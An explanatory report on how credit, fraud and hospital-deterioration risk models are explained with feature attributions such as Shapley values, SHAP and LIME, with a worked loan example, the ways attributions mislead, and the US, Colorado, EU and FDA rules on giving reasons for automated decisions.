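# Feature attributions in credit, fraud and clinical risk models: how analysts use them and what errors cost

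## How a risk score is explained, and who acts on the explanation

A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from what an organisation knows about a person or an event. It represents the chance of an unwelcome event, such as a loan default, a fraudulent payment or a patient's sudden decline on a hospital ward. Each input to the model is called a feature, such as card utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use), the amount of a payment or a patient's blood pressure. Older scores added up a few weighted features, and anyone could check the sum. Many newer scores come from models with dozens of features whose effects depend on one another, so nobody can read the reason for a score directly from the model.

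Organisations therefore often add a feature attribution, a list that divides a person's score into one numerical contribution per feature. It is usually a post-hoc explanation, computed by a separate method after training without changing the model. The analyst is the credit reviewer, fraud reviewer or clinician who reads the score and the list and then acts on them. Analysts' working conditions differ a good deal, above all in how much time they have.

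### The refused loan application

A lender's model usually outputs a probability of default, the chance that the applicant fails to repay within a set period. The lender approves applicants at or below a chosen cutoff and declines those above it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the model-risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, adds that the real process is usually more complex and that a person guided by the model may make the final decision.

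The model's arithmetic is mostly in log odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log odds of about −1.39. Adding about 0.69 to the log odds doubles the odds, whatever the applicant's starting point. This scale is useful because feature contributions can be added together on it. In logistic regression, the traditional tool of credit scoring, the log odds are a constant plus one weighted term per feature, so the terms give an exact attribution, as *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

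Many lenders now also use gradient-boosted trees. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features and outputs a number. Training builds the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Because a tree can test missed payments after testing utilisation, the effect of one on the score may depend on the other. This joint effect is called an interaction, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the two features.

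To explain a refusal, the lender also has to compare the applicant with a reference, which is a case or a population whose score serves as the starting point. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly choose a point with very high values on every feature, and suggest that medians might be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses actual applicants whose estimated risk is at or just below the cutoff.

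The reviewer then has a list showing how much each feature contributes to the gap between the applicant and the reference. A recent missed payment may account for much of the gap and utilisation for somewhat less, while a long credit history has a negative contribution that partly offsets them. Related features are grouped first. Geng and colleagues, whose model stores home ownership as four separate columns, add the four contributions into one entry. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as a single block, because utilisation is balance divided by limit and changing only one of the three would describe a borrower who could not exist.

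The reviewer picks entries from this list for the letter to the applicant, because US law entitles people to the specific reasons for a refusal. The reviewer may also question the refusal itself, for instance if the largest contribution comes from a record that looks wrong. A US lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, so the reviewer normally has time to open the file.

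### The flagged payment

A fraud reviewer has about a minute to judge each payment. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022) worked with the same large online retailer and the same three professional reviewers. The retailer's model, a random forest, averages many decision trees to give every payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Reviewers get the payments in between, where the model is least sure, plus some that the retailer's own rules pick out. About 15% of the payments in the review band that Amarasinghe and colleagues used were fraudulent.

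The reviewer's screen shows the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location and type of the device, and the history of the card or account. In both experiments, the attribution listed six features with their contributions, ranked by absolute size. Features that pushed the score towards fraud were marked in red, and those that pushed it away in green. Jesus and colleagues rewrote the feature names in ordinary language and converted units, for example from seconds to days. The model had 111 features, so the reviewer never saw the contributions of the other 105, and the six shown need not add up to a meaningful total.

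The reviewer can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may call the customer. If the reviewer approves a fraudulent payment, the retailer loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. An honest customer whose payment is declined may pay another way, or may buy elsewhere and not come back. Escalation is much more likely to reach the right answer, but Amarasinghe and colleagues count it as 600 seconds of extra time. Average decision times ranged from 51 to 79 seconds in their experiment, depending on what the screen showed, and from 43 to 60 seconds in the earlier one. At that pace, a reviewer can glance at a list of six features and compare it with the transaction, but has little time to check whether the list is right.

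### The deterioration alert

Hospitals have long used simple charts of vital signs, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), to decide when to call a rapid response team to a ward. Newer systems compute a score from the electronic record. At Stanford Hospital, a logistic regression supplied by the records company Epic combines 31 measures every 15 minutes into a score from 0 to 100. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), when a patient's score reaches the cutoff of 65, a flag appears beside the patient's name, a banner opens with the chart, and an alert goes to the clinician's mobile device. The clinician examines the patient and judges whether the alert makes sense, then gathers the team for a short huddle. The team works through a checklist that covers the likely reason for the decline,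 the vital signs and airway, changes to care, and what to do if the patient gets worse.

The designers did not show clinicians the exact score, because the model did not separate patients well enough for a difference between two high scores to mean much. Clinicians instead read that the patient has a 1 in 5 chance of needing a rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. Holdsworth and colleagues do not mention the alert listing contributing features. The team looks for the reason at the bedside, as the first item on its checklist.

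Other systems do show a reason on screen. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed Australian intensive-care staff a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning of deterioration. One view lists the patients at risk with their vital signs over the past 24 hours. A second shows the three factors that contributed most to the chosen patient's prediction, in descending order. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, SHAP, a method described below, is the most common form of explanation in models for sepsis patients in intensive care, but researchers mostly use it to rank features across all patients and seldom connect it to a treatment decision for an individual patient.

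The time a clinician has to act on a score is harder to specify than the minute a fraud reviewer has. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a gradient-boosted model with 97 features that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for use on wards. Its score also runs from 0 to 100, with cutoffs at 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk, and patients crossed the high-risk cutoff a median of 5 hours before they died or moved to intensive care. In a different group of hospitals, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* reports medians of 11 hours for an eCART model, 8 for NEWS and 1 for Epic's index. Clinicians spend only part of that time on the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a sepsis warning system with which clinicians entered an evaluation within one hour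 for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%.

Most alerts are also false alarms in the narrow sense that neither death nor transfer to intensive care follows within 24 hours. About 14% of eCARTv5 scores at or above 97 preceded either outcome in that time. The vendor, AgileMD, accordingly describes the score as for reference only in its *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* and expects clinicians to weigh it with its trend and the patient's circumstances. An attribution is supposed to help them do this by showing which measurement to check again.

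### The Shapley value, worked by hand

Suppose only two features matter in a lender's model. Compared with a reference applicant who has neither, high utilisation adds 1.0 to the log odds of default and a recent missed payment adds 0.8. If an applicant has both, the interaction adds a further 0.6. The cutoff is 1.2 above the reference applicant's log odds.

| Applicant's record | Log odds above the reference | Decision |
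|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | Approve |
| High utilisation only | 1.0 | Approve |
| Recent missed payment only | 0.8 | Approve |
| Both | 2.4 | Refuse |

An applicant with both features is 2.4 above the reference, so the lender refuses the loan. If the reference applicant had a 2% chance of default, the cutoff would correspond to about 6.3% and this applicant to about 18.4%. The reviewer wants to know how much of the 2.4 belongs to each feature. The 1.0 and 0.8 that the features add on their own are easy to assign, but the remaining 0.6 arises only when both are present.

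One way to divide the gap between the features is to start from the reference and introduce the applicant's features one at a time. If utilisation comes first, it adds 1.0, and the missed payment then adds 1.4, which is its own 0.8 plus 0.6 from the interaction. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 0.8 and utilisation adds 1.6. The interaction is always included in the contribution of the feature that comes last. Averaging over the two orders gives (1.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.3 for utilisation and (0.8 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.1 for the missed payment, which add up to the full gap of 2.4.

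These averages are Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 used the same idea to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with a set *N* of *n* features, the value of feature *k* is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is any group of features that does not include *k*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The bracket is the change in output when *k* joins *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *k*. The formula therefore averages the change a feature makes over every order, and an interaction between two features is split equally between them.

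The formula doesn't specify what value an absent feature should have. Nair and colleagues use the reference applicant's value, as in the example above. This version is called Baseline Shapley. It only requires running the model on mixtures of the two records, four times for two features and eight times for three.

### SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter

The number of mixtures doubles with every feature. For the 97 features of eCARTv5 it would be around 10²⁹, too many to calculate directly. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions. SHAP usually uses a population as its reference. The output with no features known is the model's average over that population, and an absent feature is averaged over the values that other people have. The contributions then add up to the difference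 between the average output and this person's.

Two variants are common. Kernel SHAP works with any model. It runs the model on a sample of feature groups and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression on the results, so the estimates have some sampling error. Tree SHAP works only with models made of decision trees, and uses their branching structure to compute the same kind of average without going through the groups one by one. Both give results in the units of the model's output, often log odds, which need explaining. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff mostly found the coloured SHAP bars intuitive, but several did not understand the axis labels until an interviewer explained them.

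LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the case, runs the risk model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the score changes near the case, and they need not add up to the difference between its score and that of a chosen reference.

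In the credit example, if LIME gave equal weight to all four rows of the table, its linear model would have coefficients of 1.3 and 1.1, the same as the Shapley values. If it gave almost no weight to the row that differs from the applicant in both features, the coefficients would be 1.6 and 1.4, which sum to 3.0, more than the entire gap. Each fit is correct for the neighbourhood it covers. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for explaining refusals when the applicant and the reference are far apart, because a straight line that fits well near the applicant may fit badly on the way to the reference.

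LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so Jesus and colleagues fixed the random seed and used 5,000 copies per case. Fixing the seed means a second run gives the same list, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary. Their third method, TreeInterpreter, follows a case down each decision tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature the tree has just split on.

### Three ways an attribution can mislead

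An attribution may misdescribe what the model did with a case, perhaps because a linear approximation was poor or a sample was too small. If the lender's display had given 1.0 for utilisation and 0.8 for the missed payment, it would have left a quarter of the gap unexplained. How accurately an attribution describes the model is usually called its faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who consults an explanation to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

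Faithfulness is awkward to measure because researchers use several different tests for it. They can check whether the attribution correctly predicts how the score moves when the inputs change. They can also keep only the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much of the score remains, or delete those features and measure how much of the score is lost. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. A vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful is therefore of little use to a hospital or a bank until the vendor names the test.

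Instability is a separate problem. The list of reasons can change while the person's record stays the same, because somebody retrained the model, used another random seed or switched explanation methods. In one of Rahman and colleagues' scenarios, two methods explained the same correct alert. One method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the ward's alarm, but the other method's three factors did not include it. In the fraud study, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across all its explanations, SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter used 107.

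When two methods list different factors for the same score, one may be misreporting the model, or both may be accurate about slightly different comparisons. The disagreement alone doesn't show which list, if either, is wrong. The list can also change when the applicant is compared with a different group. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, this moves one applicant's leading factor from missed payments to card debt. The resulting list is arbitrary if the comparison group was just a software default, but not if the lender had a good reason for choosing it.

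An analyst can misread a faithful and stable list by taking a correct attribution, which describes the model, for a statement about causes or for advice. Take the refused applicant again, with 1.3 for utilisation and 1.1 for the missed payment. A reviewer might subtract 1.1 from 2.4, get 1.3, which is still above the cutoff of 1.2, and tell the applicant that a clean payment record would not have been enough. But the table shows that without the missed payment the applicant would have been at 1.0, and the lender would have approved the loan. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because the Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to utilisation, while removing either feature removes the whole interaction.

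That mistake is about what the model would do. Treating an attribution as a cause of the outcome itself is riskier still. A model learns which features accompany default, fraud or deterioration in past records, so an attribution doesn't show that a feature causes any of them. Paying down a card may lower an applicant's risk score without making the applicant any more likely to repay. A red bar beside a new delivery address means that the address raised the fraud score, which could also happen to a customer who has just moved house. On a hospital ward, the error could be dangerous. The concentration of oxygen that a patient receives is among the most important features in eCARTv5, and staff give more oxygen to patients who are already struggling to breathe. A display could correctly list oxygen as a reason for a high score, but a clinician who took it for a cause of deterioration would turn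 it down.

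## What laws and supervisors expect of lenders, fraud teams and clinicians

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant accurate reasons but may choose how to find them. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Fraud reviewers and clinicians rarely have to give the customer or patient an explanation, although a bank may have to explain a suspicion to the authorities, and a software maker may have to show a doctor the basis of a recommendation. None of these rules requires feature attributions, which matter legally because organisations use them to produce the reasons or information that the rules do require.

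### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the detailed duties in Regulation B. The main provision, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, sets a 30-day limit for notifying people of refused applications and of adverse action on an existing account, such as closing it or worsening its terms. The adverse action notice must normally be in writing, and must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the applicant then asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally.

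The reasons a lender gives applicants must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't simply tell them that they fell short of its internal standards or missed the passing score.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also gives official interpretations of the regulation's rules on reasons. Comment 9(b)(2)-1 sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Under 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. Comment 9(b)(2)-3 allows the lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, 9(b)(2)-4 says the lender may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car.

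A display that always shows four factors could therefore leave out a principal reason if a fifth factor mattered about as much as the fourth. Splitting one factor across several columns creates a similar risk, because each column's contribution may be too small to appear on the list. Adding the contributions together first, as Geng and colleagues do with home ownership, avoids this.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 requires no particular method for picking the reasons but gives two examples, both suited to a scorecard that awards points for each factor. In the first, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. If an applicant earned 10 points for payment history and the comparison group averaged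 35, the shortfall on that factor would be 25. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either example.

A gradient-boosted model does not assign separate points to payment history, so a lender that uses one cannot make either comparison directly. It can compute an attribution instead, but must then argue that the results are substantially similar to those of a calculation it cannot perform, and the comment gives no measure of similarity. The choice of reference probably matters most to that argument. Sudjianto and Burakov's reference, applicants at or just below the risk cutoff, closely matches the first comparison. SHAP with all applicants as its population resembles the second. A hypothetical applicant with very high values on every feature, which Nair and colleagues describe as a common choice, matches neither. Since the CFPB accepts both comparison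 groups, two lenders with identical models could send the same person different reasons without either breaking the rule.

The comments also limit when a reviewer may copy reasons from the model. If an application passes the scoring stage but a reviewer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the reviewer considered, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the reviewer refuses the application after reading the file, the reasons must come from both stages. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as automatic rejection after a bankruptcy, the lender must name the factor that triggered the rule. A reviewer who pastes the top SHAP entries into every letter would get some of these cases wrong, even if the entries described the model accurately.

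The Fair Credit Reporting Act often adds a second list to the same letter. A lender that used a credit score in the refusal must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain only the credit score, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA's requirement to give the reasons for the lender's own decision.

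Shanklin and colleagues argue that the wording of these rules and the purposes of the legislation both require reasons faithful to the model. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for ranking possible sets of reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. They find that the form and purpose of the notice support some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. To settle the legal question, a lender therefore has to explain why its faithfulness test suits a refusal letter, as well as report that its explanations passed.

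### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars advising the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse action. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own method as a defence.

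The most direct federal statement about post-hoc explanations of credit models is in an endnote to the circular. According to the endnote, these explanations are approximations, the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, and validation may be impossible for less interpretable models. The endnote neither endorses nor bans SHAP or LIME. LIME explanations and Shapley values estimated from a sample are approximations. An exactly computed Shapley value has no sampling error, but the lender would still have to show that the chosen reference and the treatment of absent features lead to the right reasons.

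The agency drew on two federal appeals court rulings, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) and *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), and on the Act's legislative history to explain why accurate reasons matter. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal have less room to discriminate. Applicants learn what to improve, and can correct the record if the lender acted on a mistake. An inaccurate reason defeats this last purpose, because an applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment won't look for it if the letter cites card utilisation.

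Under the CFPB's Circular 2023-03, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), a lender could not rely on the checklists of reasons in the regulation's sample forms if the listed reasons did not specifically and accurately describe its own. Broad statements that obscured the real reason were also unacceptable, according to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023). BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* gives one of the agency's examples. If a model refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Software that translates model features into stock phrases can easily make this error, even when the attribution is correct.

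On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Acting director Russell Vought gave general reasons in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). He wrote that the agency now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it saw no reliance on the old documents that would justify keeping them. He also wrote that many guidance documents had gone beyond the law, but did not cite either circular as an example. He said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

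The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official comments. Lenders must still accurately describe the factors they scored. Under an official comment on the sample forms, quoted in the 2022 circular, they still cannot just tick the closest reason listed. Lenders no longer have the explicit warning that post-hoc explanations need validation, but it is hard to see how they could know their reasons were accurate without some validation. The CFPB is also not the only enforcer. According to its notice, state attorneys general and other federal agencies have authority over many of the same companies.

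Consumer groups have asked Congress to make sure that existing law is enforced. In an August 2026 response to questions from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) pointed out that federal law already requires lenders to explain adverse decisions. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged regulators not to accept model complexity as an excuse.

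### What the 2026 change to Regulation B left in place

A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Under the effects test, a lender could break the law through disparate impact, which means that a neutral policy disproportionately excluded a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact under ECOA.

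The three areas the CFPB rule revised do not include adverse action notices, and the official comments on reasons still stood after the rule took effect. It is less settled whether ECOA itself permits disparate impact claims. The regulation had referred to the effects test since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's new reading.

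Lenders must still name any feature that was a principal reason for a refusal, including one that is neutral on its face but closely tracks applicants' race. After the change, however, the CFPB will no longer use such a feature's statistical effect on a racial group as grounds for action. Better Markets argues that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination through such proxies. Feature attributions cannot replace that analysis, because they explain one applicant's score and disparate impact is a difference between groups.

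### What bank supervisors expect

Regulation B governs the letter to the applicant. Federal supervisors also care whether a bank's models work, because a bad model can lose the bank money. From 2011 their main guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

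The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, validate and monitor models, how they assign responsibility for them, and how they handle products bought from vendors. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition includes a gradient-boosted credit score but not a fixed rule that sends every payment above a certain amount to a reviewer. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

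None of the guidance is enforceable, and the OCC (2026) told banks in its news release that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. A bank's model validator can therefore cite the guidance as good practice when asking for a test of the explanation method, but can't warn managers that the OCC will object if they refuse. Regulation B would be a better argument for the test because it is binding and requires the reasons the method produces to be accurate.

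The legal status of such guidance has been in doubt before. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, though it was labeled guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks about their models, whatever the new document is called.

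The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence, from the new guidance. If a bank uses a gradient-boosted model to score applicants and a language model to turn the attributions into sentences, the guidance covers only the scoring model, even though a mistake by either model could put a false reason in the letter. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern their least understood systems on their own.

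Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, the OCC named lack of explainability as one of the governance challenges of advanced AI. On 4 November the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners that covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for artificial intelligence in general. In a footnote, the OCC notes that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models, and that its April guidance, Bulletin 2026-13, applies to models that are neither. An ordinary credit score with a SHAP display therefore falls mainly under the April guidance.

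Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as only one of nine factors that a bank could consider under the OCC's framework when it classifies the risk of a use. Other factors include the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. Under the framework, AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, but its complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It distinguishes a person who approves an output before use from one who monitors the system and can intervene. A credit reviewer who signs each refusal would be in the first role, but the framework does not make that approval a substitute for accurate reasons.

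Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complained that the OCC had not addressed the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also thought the OCC had neglected the responsibility of boards and senior managers, and had been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

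Better Markets' complaint about applicants is right about the framework, but Regulation B already entitles applicants to reasons, as the group itself told Congress in August. The missing part is a supervisor's commitment to check those reasons. Independent audits of lending models, which the group also proposes, would address that gap more directly than a new guarantee of an explanation. The group's complaint about inconsistency also has some support. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require a separate risk appetite (a limit on how much of a risk the bank will accept), but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards may set one for AI. The summary does give boards and senior managers a role, though an optional one.

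### Colorado's additional duties from 2027

States can add to the federal duties. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes three duties under the law. Banks must disclose the use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give people a way to correct inaccuracies.

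A federal notice lists a few principal reasons and may omit the values behind them. The Colorado disclosure, as Crosman describes it, contains the data but doesn't rank the items by importance. With both, an applicant could see that missed payments were a main reason, look up the number the model received, and dispute it. An attribution could help a bank decide which items to list first, but it couldn't justify leaving out an item whose contribution was small.

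Colorado's rules also apply after the original loan decision. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of financial services. The rules specify when a company may decline a customer's request for human review.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

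In the EU, credit decisions fall under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. When such a decision is made, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the decision's significance and likely consequences.

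In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, one of which had refused a woman a loan. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Without this ruling, neither company might have owed her an explanation, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

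The case concerned an outside agency, but it implies that a lender's own reviewer who almost always follows the score may not make the decision any less automated. Showing the reviewer a feature list wouldn't change that unless the reviewer used it to question scores.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every calculation step would not be enough, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or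 a national court, which would weigh the competing interests.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A Shapley value does not measure this. In the worked loan example, running the model without the missed payment showed that a clean payment record would have led to approval. A lender that wants to follow the Court's suggestion should report the results of changes like this one, and may use an attribution to choose which changes to try.

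The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III says include those used to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it transparent enough for the lender's staff to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe any features that explain that output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay alert to automation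 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't specify any. A SHAP display could help a provider meet these requirements, but the provider could hardly claim that lending staff can interpret the output correctly if they routinely misread the display.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives applicants whom a lender's decision significantly affects the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender must provide it even if a person made the final decision with the system's help. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its effect on consumer credit may be limited.

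Under the Act's original text, all three articles apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. A lender therefore needs to check the dates in the Act as amended.

### What fraud reviewers have to explain

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, with an exception for AI systems used to detect financial fraud. The provider of a payment fraud model therefore has no duty under Articles 13 and 14 to help reviewers interpret the score, and a customer whose payment the model blocks has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so if a bank also used its fraud score to decide whether an applicant could repay, that second use would probably still be high-risk.

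The GDPR has no corresponding exception for fraud models, although member states can restrict access to information to protect criminal investigations. A customer's right to meaningful information about an automatically rejected payment would depend largely on how seriously the rejection affected them. Losing the use of a bank account would be much more likely to qualify than a failed purchase. The SCHUFA reasoning could matter for payments that go to a reviewer if reviewers almost always followed the score.

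In the United States, Regulation B generally does not treat a refusal to authorise a transaction at the point of sale as adverse action, so a shopper whose card payment is refused usually has no right to the principal reasons. A loan applicant turned down on suspicion of fraud generally does have that right, because the lender has still refused credit. Regulation E, another federal rule, covers customers' reports of unauthorised electronic transfers. If the bank concludes that no error occurred, it must tell the customer about the right to request the documents it relied on and explain its findings in writing, which a fraud score alone would do poorly.

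US banks must also file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, on suspected crimes that meet certain conditions, generally including a minimum of $5,000. They normally have 30 days after first detecting the facts, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. FinCEN asks for a narrative that explains who was involved, what happened, when and where, how the person did it and why it is suspicious. The bank must not tell the subject about the report, so the narrative is written for investigators.

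An attribution can help the reviewer find material for this narrative, but it cannot replace the facts. "New delivery address raised the fraud score" describes only the model, whereas an investigator can check a statement about conduct, such as "Four cardholders in different states sent goods to the same address within two days." The reviewer therefore has to go from the attribution back to the transaction records, and may find an innocent explanation there.

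When the US bank supervisors issued their April 2026 guidance, the OCC rescinded a 2021 statement about models that banks use to detect money laundering. Those models now come under the same general and unenforceable guidance as credit models, unless they are generative or agentic. Online retailers, such as the one in the fraud experiments, are generally outside both the banking guidance and the duty to file suspicious activity reports, and they mostly decide for themselves what their reviewers record about a decision.

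### What clinicians must be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that gives clinicians recommendations they can check. To qualify, the software must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision, and it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor. It must also allow the professional to independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

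In its 2022 guidance on the independent review test, the FDA recommended that makers describe the software's intended use, input data, underlying logic in plain language, and validation results. It also recommended that clinicians see relevant information about the individual patient, including whether any data are missing. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software, but it could not remove the test itself because the test is in the statute.

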